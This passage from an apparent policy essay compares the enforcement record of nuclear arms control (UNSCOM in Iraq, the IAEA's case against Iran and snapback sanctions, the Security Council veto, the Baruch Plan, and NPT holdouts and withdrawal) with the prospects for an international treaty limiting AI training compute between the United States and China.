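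Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. In September guards kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Iraq usually gave way because coalition aircraft were still close by and it wanted the Council to lift an embargo on its oil. The United States or Britain could keep the embargo in place by vetoing any resolution to lift it.

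UNSCOM needed foreign intelligence to find what Iraq was hiding. Governments supplied it and lent the commission staff, whom they continued to pay. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Some of the intercepts helped inspectors learn what Iraq was concealing, but they could also help an air force locate Saddam. American agents had reportedly hidden some of the listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied letting anyone use the commission for spying.

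UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, and Iraq refused to let them return. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade, and they left the following March, before the invasion began.

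American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons left. The inspections and the embargo had therefore largely worked. But in early 2003 UNMOVIC could not yet account for all the old stocks, and the US government treated these gaps in verification as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Iraq accepted these powers because it had lost a war, and governments negotiating an AI treaty in peacetime are unlikely to grant them. But the spying dispute could recur even under a much weaker treaty, because an AI agency would probably borrow experts from the countries whose companies lead the field. The companies under inspection would want to know who was paying those experts.

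### Sanctions on Iran and the snapback rule

Iran's case began in August 2002, when an exile opposition group revealed that the government was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and another nuclear facility at Arak. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. In July the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and the Council adopted four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. The United States and the EU added sanctions on Iranian oil and banks, which did much more economic damage than the Council's.

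Iran kept building centrifuges throughout. It had 164 working in a single linked group in early 2006 and about 19,000 installed by 2013. The sanctions did not stop the programme, although they probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. It also agreed that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. In return it got relief from the UN sanctions and many of the European and American ones.

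Western negotiators expected Russia or China to veto any new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they wrote a rule known as *snapback* into the deal. Any party could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously in breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a deadlock in the Council would restore sanctions rather than block them, as it normally does.

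The rule was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and only parties to the deal could use it. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. When it tried to trigger snapback in 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it had given up the right by leaving.

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is technically close to the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons.

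### From finding to referral in 15 months

The agency was meanwhile investigating uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The Board adopted a series of resolutions about them from June 2020, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, none formally found Iran in breach until June 2025. In November 2024 the Board had asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a full assessment of the unanswered questions. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

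On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Board would need another vote to report Iran to the Security Council. On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for the next day.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the inspectors cancelled their visit. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Neither the Board nor the Security Council had authorised the attacks. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November, so the Board's vote hardly caused the attacks. Iranian officials nevertheless accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext.

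The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that no national law could suspend the safeguards agreement. According to an IAEA report of November 2025, the strikes had hit seven facilities that held nuclear material, and inspectors had seen none of them since. Inspectors did return to several undamaged facilities. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran did not send the report it had promised on the bombed sites.

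Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback on 28 August. The Security Council passed no resolution to stop the UN sanctions, so they returned on 28 September, three weeks before the rule expired. As snapback's designers intended, Russia and China could not block the decision. But both governments declared it invalid, and the UN cannot make them apply the sanctions to their own trade with Iran.

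On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The war and an American naval blockade were still going on in late November. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were hit again, though not on the scale of the June 2025 strikes.

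The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, expected both countries to block any Council action. He called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

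Article XII.C anticipates that the Board will report to the Security Council before penalties follow. Iran suffered air strikes one day after the finding, UN sanctions after three and a half months, and a second war after eight months, all before the Board made its report.

### The missing uranium and the argument over inspections

Just before the June 2025 strikes, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was about 10.6 significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg and worked out the rest from operating records. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of this remains at one site, but the agency can't check. It aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month. By the Board's meeting in November 2026, inspectors had not seen any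 of the stock for 17 months, and they had never seen the new plant at Isfahan. In a report quoted by Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admitted that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

At that meeting, on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Grossi told the Board that in the past quarter Iran had admitted inspectors only to the undamaged Bushehr power station. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Iran's delegation asked whether the demand for immediate inspections could be anything other than "an attempt to gather intelligence for a renewed attack". The delegation pointed to an American offer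 of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that the agency had lost track of the uranium because of the bombing and was blaming the victim. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* also reports his complaint that the Board had never condemned the attacks, though it had condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Ten days later the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said Iran would not readmit inspectors until the Board condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*.

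Iran's fear is reasonable, because a report on where the uranium is and how deeply it is buried under rubble would be very useful to anyone planning another strike. The agency promises confidentiality, but UNSCOM's history gives Iran reason to doubt that such promises always hold. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran has also told the agency it remains committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allow.

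But the fear doesn't explain why Iran has also kept inspectors out of undamaged facilities whose locations everyone already knows. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* reports that Iran wants access to form part of a wider settlement of the war, so it can also use the uncertainty about its uranium to bargain.

An AI agency would face the same difficulty if states came to see one another's data centres as military threats. Its register would list every large site and the number of chips there, which is roughly the information a state would need to plan an air strike. Governments would have to trust that the register would stay secret. They would also have to trust that nobody would attack a site under inspection, which the IAEA has been unable to guarantee.

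### When a penalty deters

Even a slow and uncertain penalty may discourage some violators. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a calculation of costs and benefits. A simple version of his reasoning is that someone will hold back from a breach if:

gain from the breach < chance of punishment × loss if punished

As with the five steps of enforcement, the chances multiply. Suppose that inspectors detect nine breaches in ten, that the Board confirms seven in ten of those, and that other states act on half of the confirmed ones:

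0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315

Violators then suffer a penalty a little less than one time in three, so the loss must be more than about 3.2 times the gain (1 ÷ 0.315) to deter them. These numbers are invented, and six cases are too few to estimate real ones, but they show why acting on confirmed breaches more often would help more than detecting more of them. With perfect detection, the loss would still have to be 2.9 times the gain. If other states acted on every confirmed breach, it would have to be only 1.6 times the gain. If a violator had an ally with a veto and the chance of action fell to one in twenty, the loss would have to be 32 times the gain, and better detection couldn't make up for that.

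The condition also assumes that the penalty can still hurt when it is imposed. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the programme five days later. By then the government had the weapon it wanted and was much more dangerous to attack, so the worst penalty it was likely to face had shrunk. A government that expects to reach that point before the penalty comes has little reason to be deterred.

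A training run that broke an AI treaty might take three months, whereas the IAEA's Board took 15 months to get from its finding on Iran to a referral. In that time, a developer could finish five such runs and copy the resulting models to other countries. Sanctions would punish the developer without removing the models. If the models gave the developer's government a military advantage, other states might hesitate to impose sanctions.

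Snapback takes 30 days, so it could take effect before the run ended if inspectors noticed the run in its first two months. But snapback can only restore a penalty that states have already agreed on and suspended. An AI treaty would have to create such a penalty in advance, for example by making the supply of chips lapse unless members voted to continue it. Even then, a developer that already had enough chips could finish the run. Someone would have to stop the run to deprive the developer of the gain, and the IAEA has no equivalent power to stop enrichment at a plant.

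## Enforcement against the most powerful states

All six states that the IAEA's Board has found in breach had joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. The Board has never made such a finding against the United States, Russia, China, France or the United Kingdom. The NPT lets those five keep their weapons and doesn't require them to accept safeguards, so there is little the agency could find them in breach of.

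An AI treaty could not copy this exemption. Gomes cites estimates that the United States and China have about 90% of the total computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters. A treaty that left them out would not cover most of the work it was meant to control, so it would have to bind the two strongest states before any others.

### Five states outside the main rule

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and five countries qualify. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith about giving up their own.

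While diplomats were negotiating the treaty, West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries complained that it was unfair to inspect only members without nuclear weapons. They argued that inspections would cost their companies money and might leak trade secrets to American competitors, which would not be inspected. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspection as well. Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China later followed.

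The resulting *voluntary-offer agreements* let the government decide which facilities to open to inspection. The agency chooses which of these to inspect, and the government can later remove a facility from the list. The American list has included more than 200 facilities, but the agency has usually inspected only a handful. The agency has little money, and little reason to check whether one bomb's worth of plutonium is missing in a country that openly has thousands of bombs. The United States also has an Additional Protocol, but it kept the right to exclude anything of direct significance to its national security.

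The voluntary offers helped to win over countries that feared a commercial disadvantage, and nobody expected them to catch a violation. An AI treaty on the same lines would let the United States and China show inspectors the data centres that run models for customers and keep them out of those used to train new ones.

### How the veto protects its holders

Even if both countries accepted full inspection, the IAEA could not get a penalty past the Security Council. The agency's Board decides by vote and no member has a veto, so it could report Iran in September 2026 over Russian and Chinese objections. In the Council, a decision needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members, the same five countries that the NPT exempts, can block it by voting against it.

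The UN Charter requires a country to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. But the rule doesn't cover votes on sanctions or military force, so a permanent member can block penalties against itself. In practice, it can also block other measures. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with the judgment. Eleven members voted in favour, but the United States vetoed the resolution. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, again with 11 votes in favour.

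A veto can also stop monitoring. For 15 years a panel of UN experts documented how North Korea evaded sanctions, including with Russian help. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel shut down a month later. The sanctions remain in force because ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

Removing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify. An AI treaty could bypass the Council by setting its penalties in advance, as the snapback rule did for Iran. But Iran had no veto, and the five permanent members had agreed on how to treat it. For an AI treaty, the United States and China would have to agree to penalties on themselves.

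### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Governments considered a much stronger nuclear agency before they settled for the IAEA. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, led a committee to prepare the American position. The committee relied on five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public electricity company. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* in March.

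The consultants first considered a treaty that would ban bombs and have inspectors check national nuclear plants, roughly as the NPT later did, and concluded that it would fail. A country making fuel for power stations goes through most of the steps needed for a bomb, so the inspectors would often have to judge its government's intentions. Governments would suspect each other of preparing to break the treaty, and would prepare to do so themselves. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want a career of checking other people's work, and without such scientists the inspectorate would fall behind the plants it inspected.

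The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed taking dangerous nuclear activities away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and own and run every plant that enriched uranium or produced plutonium in quantity. It would also do research, including on explosives, to stay ahead of anyone who might cheat. Countries could still run small research reactors and use radioactive materials in medicine under licence.

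This would have made violations far easier to recognise. If only the Authority may operate an enrichment plant, any other enrichment plant is illegal, and inspectors don't need to determine its purpose. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would reveal its intentions at once, and other countries would have plants of their own to respond with.

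The scheme allowed some power reactors to stay in national hands because the consultants mistakenly thought the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it hard to use in a bomb. Weapons experts later concluded that a bomb could use plutonium of almost any composition that reactors produce.

The consultants were partly right to be pessimistic about inspection. Iraq did hide a weapons programme from the IAEA, and suspicion about Iran's intentions has dominated its case for more than twenty years. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade or so, and today only nine do. Inspection has worked better than their report predicted, at least among states that mostly didn't want the bomb or had an ally that would protect them. The United States and China both want advanced AI and neither has such an ally, so their situation is closer to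 the one the consultants worried about.

### Baruch adds punishment

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but thought the plan useless without penalties. He wanted swift and certain punishment for anyone who built a bomb or seized the authority's plants, and insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

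Acheson and Lilienthal thought this addition was a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rule. Acheson expected the clause only to give Moscow a reason to refuse. Hamilton saw the same problem in punishing a large state, and Baruch had no answer to it. His clause would have removed the legal obstacle to a penalty, but the Soviet Union could still have used its army to resist.

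Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with his own plan, which kept the veto. Every state would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy the ones it had within three months. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violators on its territory.

The Soviet Union objected to nearly every part of Baruch's plan. Most of the UN's 51 members sided with the United States at the time, so Moscow expected American allies to control the authority and, with it, an energy source the Soviet economy might come to depend on. Soviet officials saw foreign ownership of mines and factories as an attack on their sovereignty. Uranium surveys would send foreigners all over a country that kept even its maps secret, and their findings could help American bombers find targets.

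### Who gives up what first

The two plans also differed in the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only after the control system was working, and he gave no date for this. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and put its atomic industry under the authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first, with no international inspection in place to check Soviet activity.

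Either sequence required one side to give up its main advantage first and trust the other to follow. The United States had about nine bombs and the knowledge of how to build more, while the Soviet Union had secrecy. If the deal collapsed halfway, the Americans could rebuild their bombs, but the Soviets could not make the locations of their factories secret again. The United States made trust harder by exploding two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the commission was meeting.

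Negotiators usually deal with this problem by splitting the exchange into small steps that both sides take together. This method would suit limits on AI training better than it suited limits on nuclear weapons, because the United States and China could each switch off a tenth of their chips on the same day and switch them on again if the other cheated. But they would first have to reveal where the chips are, and they could not undo that disclosure. A freeze would also affect them unequally. The United States would lose the training runs that keep it ahead, while China would have to accept second place for as long as the freeze lasted.

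### Why the plan failed

On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Five days earlier, Soviet physicists in Moscow had started their first nuclear reactor. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed it in June 1948. The Soviets tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

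Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), shows that Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. On this account, Stalin saw the American monopoly as a threat that only a Soviet bomb could remove. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) puts more weight on American overconfidence. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to catch up, and officials who believed him saw little reason to compromise. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), concludes that neither government would take the risks the other required.

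In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko stress the discovery of Soviet atomic spies. The news became public in February 1946 and made it much harder for American politicians to support sharing anything. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for its lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They find that radical control can win broad support when people fear a technology, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical.

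These explanations are mostly compatible. Holloway's evidence is the hardest to dismiss, because it suggests that a more generous offer that kept the veto and set an earlier date for destroying the bombs would probably have failed too. Stalin wanted his own bomb more than he wanted a treaty. For AI, the question is whether Washington and Beijing want their own superhuman systems in the same way, or fear such systems enough to prefer that nobody has them.

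### Do treaties need penalties?

Scholars of international law returned to Baruch and Acheson's disagreement about penalties half a century later. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who had served in the US government, argued that penalties matter much less than people think. Governments negotiate treaties that suit them, so they generally intend to comply. When they fall short, it is usually because the text is unclear, they lack the money or officials to carry it out, or change takes time. The Chayeses therefore recommended reporting, technical help and patient discussion. Sanctions are expensive for the countries that impose them, and governments rarely keep them up.

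George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that a good compliance record may only mean that the treaties require little. They measure a treaty's *depth* by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A country that promises to build no more missiles than it had planned will keep its promise even if no one threatens to punish it. As treaties get deeper, states gain more by cheating, so the penalty has to grow. On this view, the high compliance the Chayeses observed can't show that deep treaties would work without penalties, because governments avoid deep treaties they don't expect to be able to enforce.

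American and Soviet arms control offers some support to each side. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles, and the two governments set up a joint commission to discuss suspected breaches in private. The commission settled several small disputes over unclear wording, much as the Chayeses would expect. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inside the country, where the treaty did not allow a radar of that kind. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar was for tracking satellites. Discussion alone did not resolve this dispute. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar only in 1989, after the United States had made clear that it would not sign a new treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood.

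The Chayeses' explanation would account for many small breaches by the United States and China. Under a treaty on training compute, a joint commission would have to resolve many unclear cases, such as whether two runs on the same model count as one. Either government might also fail to notice what a company was doing. But both countries have the money and officials to enforce a limit on their own territory, so a large secret training run would probably be deliberate. The treaty would also be very deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, since both governments would be giving up something they are spending enormous sums to get. On the evidence so far, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have the better argument about a cap on frontier AI, though the Chayeses' is better for incident reports.

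### Shutting a violator out

States can penalize a treaty violator without using military force. In *Outcasting* (2011), Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that much of international law works by excluding violators from the benefits of cooperation. Medieval churches did this when they excommunicated people. The World Trade Organization (WTO) does it by allowing a country that wins a case to raise its tariffs against the loser.

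The threat of trade retaliation has worked against the United States. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO ruled them illegal in November 2003, and the EU prepared to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that Bush needed to win the following year. He lifted the tariffs in December. The EU did not use force or need a vote that the United States could veto.

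The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeal body, complaining that the judges had exceeded their authority, until too few remained to hear a case. Since December 2019, a government that loses at the first stage has usually been able to keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The United States or China could similarly block appointments to an AI agency if its judges or directors needed both countries' approval.

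Exclusion also works only if the violator wants something that the others can withhold. The United States already largely withholds advanced chips from China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it builds its own supply. A sanction already in force can't deter a future breach, so the United States could threaten to cut off chips only if it first started selling China better ones on condition that China kept the treaty.

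China can apply comparable pressure by withholding minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that a truce over gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November 2026. Each country can therefore hurt the other, but both already use these threats in trade disputes and may not want to reserve them for AI.

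### When a treaty enforces itself

Two rivals can sometimes enforce an agreement without an agency or a court, because each can punish cheating by ending it. Game theorists call such an agreement *self-enforcing*. Whether a government keeps it depends on what the government gets in each period if both sides comply (C), while it cheats unnoticed (T), and if there is no treaty (N), and on how much it values the future.

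Suppose that it takes the other side L periods to notice the cheating and walk out, and that each period counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1. A government that complies for ever gets C ÷ (1 − δ). One that cheats gets T for L periods and N afterwards. Setting the two totals against each other and simplifying gives the condition for complying:

δ^L ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − N)

Suppose each period lasts three months and C = 3, T = 5 and N = 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5. Suppose also that each quarter carries a 20 per cent chance that one side gets so far ahead that the treaty no longer matters, so δ is 0.8. If the other side needs three quarters to respond, the left-hand side is 0.51 and complying is slightly better than cheating. If it needs four quarters, the left-hand side is 0.41 and cheating is better.

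A deeper treaty leaves less time to respond to cheating. If cheating is worth 9 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 0.75, and the other party has to respond within one quarter. These invented numbers illustrate what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom mean by depth, but they understate the temptation to cheat because they leave out the extra gain from winning the race outright.

The ABM Treaty met the condition for a long time. Missile defences are large and slow to build, so satellites could reveal a breach years before it changed the balance, and the treaty banned both sides from interfering with each other's satellites. Each side also kept enough missiles to overwhelm a partial defence. The treaty lasted thirty years without an international inspector. But a self-enforcing treaty lasts only while both sides prefer it to the alternative, and the United States, by then much stronger than Russia,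 decided that it wanted missile defences and could tolerate Russia's reaction. It withdrew in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required.

For AI, much depends on how fast each side can see what the other is doing. An agency could shorten this delay, L, from years to weeks if its inspectors could enter the data centres and both governments believed its reports. Satellites alone would not be enough. The agency would not need any power to punish, since each government would punish violations itself by restarting its own training. It would only provide early warning, which is roughly what the IAEA does well.

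Each country's threat to restart AI development if the other cheats has to be believable, so both would want to keep their chips and engineers ready. Those preparations also make cheating easier. The threat is weak against a country that thinks it would win the race, and a country that would rather have no treaty than one both sides obey has no reason to sign at all.

### Washington's refusal

The American government has said it doesn't want such a treaty. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he believes that rules should be local to reflect the needs of particular peoples. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition,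 shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy and gives governments an excuse for tyrannical control. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that fear had led the world to leave a source of abundance unused for decades. The IAEA comparison may therefore count against the proposal with this administration.

The United States did sign the summit's final declaration, along with 91 other countries and organisations, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration the year before. So the administration is willing to sign international statements that leave decisions to national governments.

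Trump repeated the refusal at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying that whoever wins in AI wins and that the United States was far ahead of China. Kratsios repeated it at the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator".

The United States may be unwilling to slow down even when it is ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks no number would satisfy them, because fear of losing makes people seize on any evidence that China is catching up. If Qian is right, better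 chip controls won't bring a treaty closer, contrary to what their supporters often say.

### China's organisation and Grossi's doubts

China is friendlier to international institutions, at least those it helps to design. According to the Irish Times, China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists its aims as making AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity. Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the poorer countries of the Global South, which want a share in the technology.

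Those aims don't include inspecting anyone's data centres, and none of the leading American developers is based in a founding country. China has good reason to support an organisation based in Shanghai with no apparent power over Chinese laboratories. Its record in arms control suggests it would be more cautious about an agency that could inspect them. China has traditionally opposed nuclear agreements with the United States, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out, and has far fewer arrangements for reducing nuclear risks with either Washington or Moscow than those two have with each other.

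Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is also sceptical. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said that algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to understand what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone to treat it all as one thing and claim to govern it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

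According to RIA's headline, Grossi opposes global control of AI, which is stronger than anything the article quotes him as saying. Common criteria and minimum guarantees could be the start of an inspection system. His point about complexity is a good argument against any agency that tried to regulate research, but it matters less for one that only counted chips. Grossi also had reason to be tactful, because Argentina had nominated him for UN Secretary-General and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate.

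### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington two days after Trump's speech at the UN. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump did not agree to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice ChinaTalk's estimate, and said he did not want to open up American work to China.

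Before the two sides' next meeting, Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he told his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips rented in other countries' data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China objected and that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

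Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check this or which operations count as major. The promise is shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because few generals want to hand a major operation to a machine anyway. Keeping it would not show that either country would keep a harder promise.

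On 20 November Trump went further, telling reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were going to set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a real change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. He did not mention an agency or say what the guardrails would be, when they would apply or how the two countries would enforce them.

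The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent for the incident channel. The two countries agreed to set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both had wanted that treaty for years, and each could detect the other's tests from outside the other's territory. They did not agree to limit the missiles themselves until 1972.

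## States outside the treaty, smugglers and companies that move

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind the about 190 other countries, and international law would let each of them refuse to join. Even if most joined, some might leave later, traders could supply the states outside the treaty, and companies could look for a government with looser rules. Nuclear treaties have faced holdouts, withdrawals and smuggling for fifty years. The best current example of a company turning to a different government comes from deep-sea mining.

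### Three countries that never joined

India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects some facilities in each country, but its Board can't find them in breach for having bombs, because they never promised not to build any.

Other states responded by restricting what they sold. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common rules. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In 1992 the group agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless that country put all its nuclear material under safeguards.

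These controls hurt India's power stations more than its weapons programme. India tested bombs again in 1998, and by 2008 it was so short of uranium that its power reactors were running at about half their capacity. That September the group exempted India from the rule, under heavy American pressure. In return India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors, but not its weapons plants. Pakistan wanted the same terms and didn't get them, though China, a member of the group since 2004, kept building reactors there.

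India went 34 years without foreign reactors before it got its exemption. Even so, a large country deciding whether to join an AI treaty might reasonably conclude that the suppliers would eventually make an exception for it.

### Leaving with the equipment

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The member must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but neither can block its withdrawal.

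Only North Korea has used the right to withdraw from the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspect sites, and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many governments thought it had to wait another three months. NPT members have never formally settled whether or when North Korea left. At their first meeting after the announcement, the chairman kept the country's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to decide.

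IAEA inspectors had monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods in North Korea since 1994. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, extracted enough plutonium from the rods for several bombs, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

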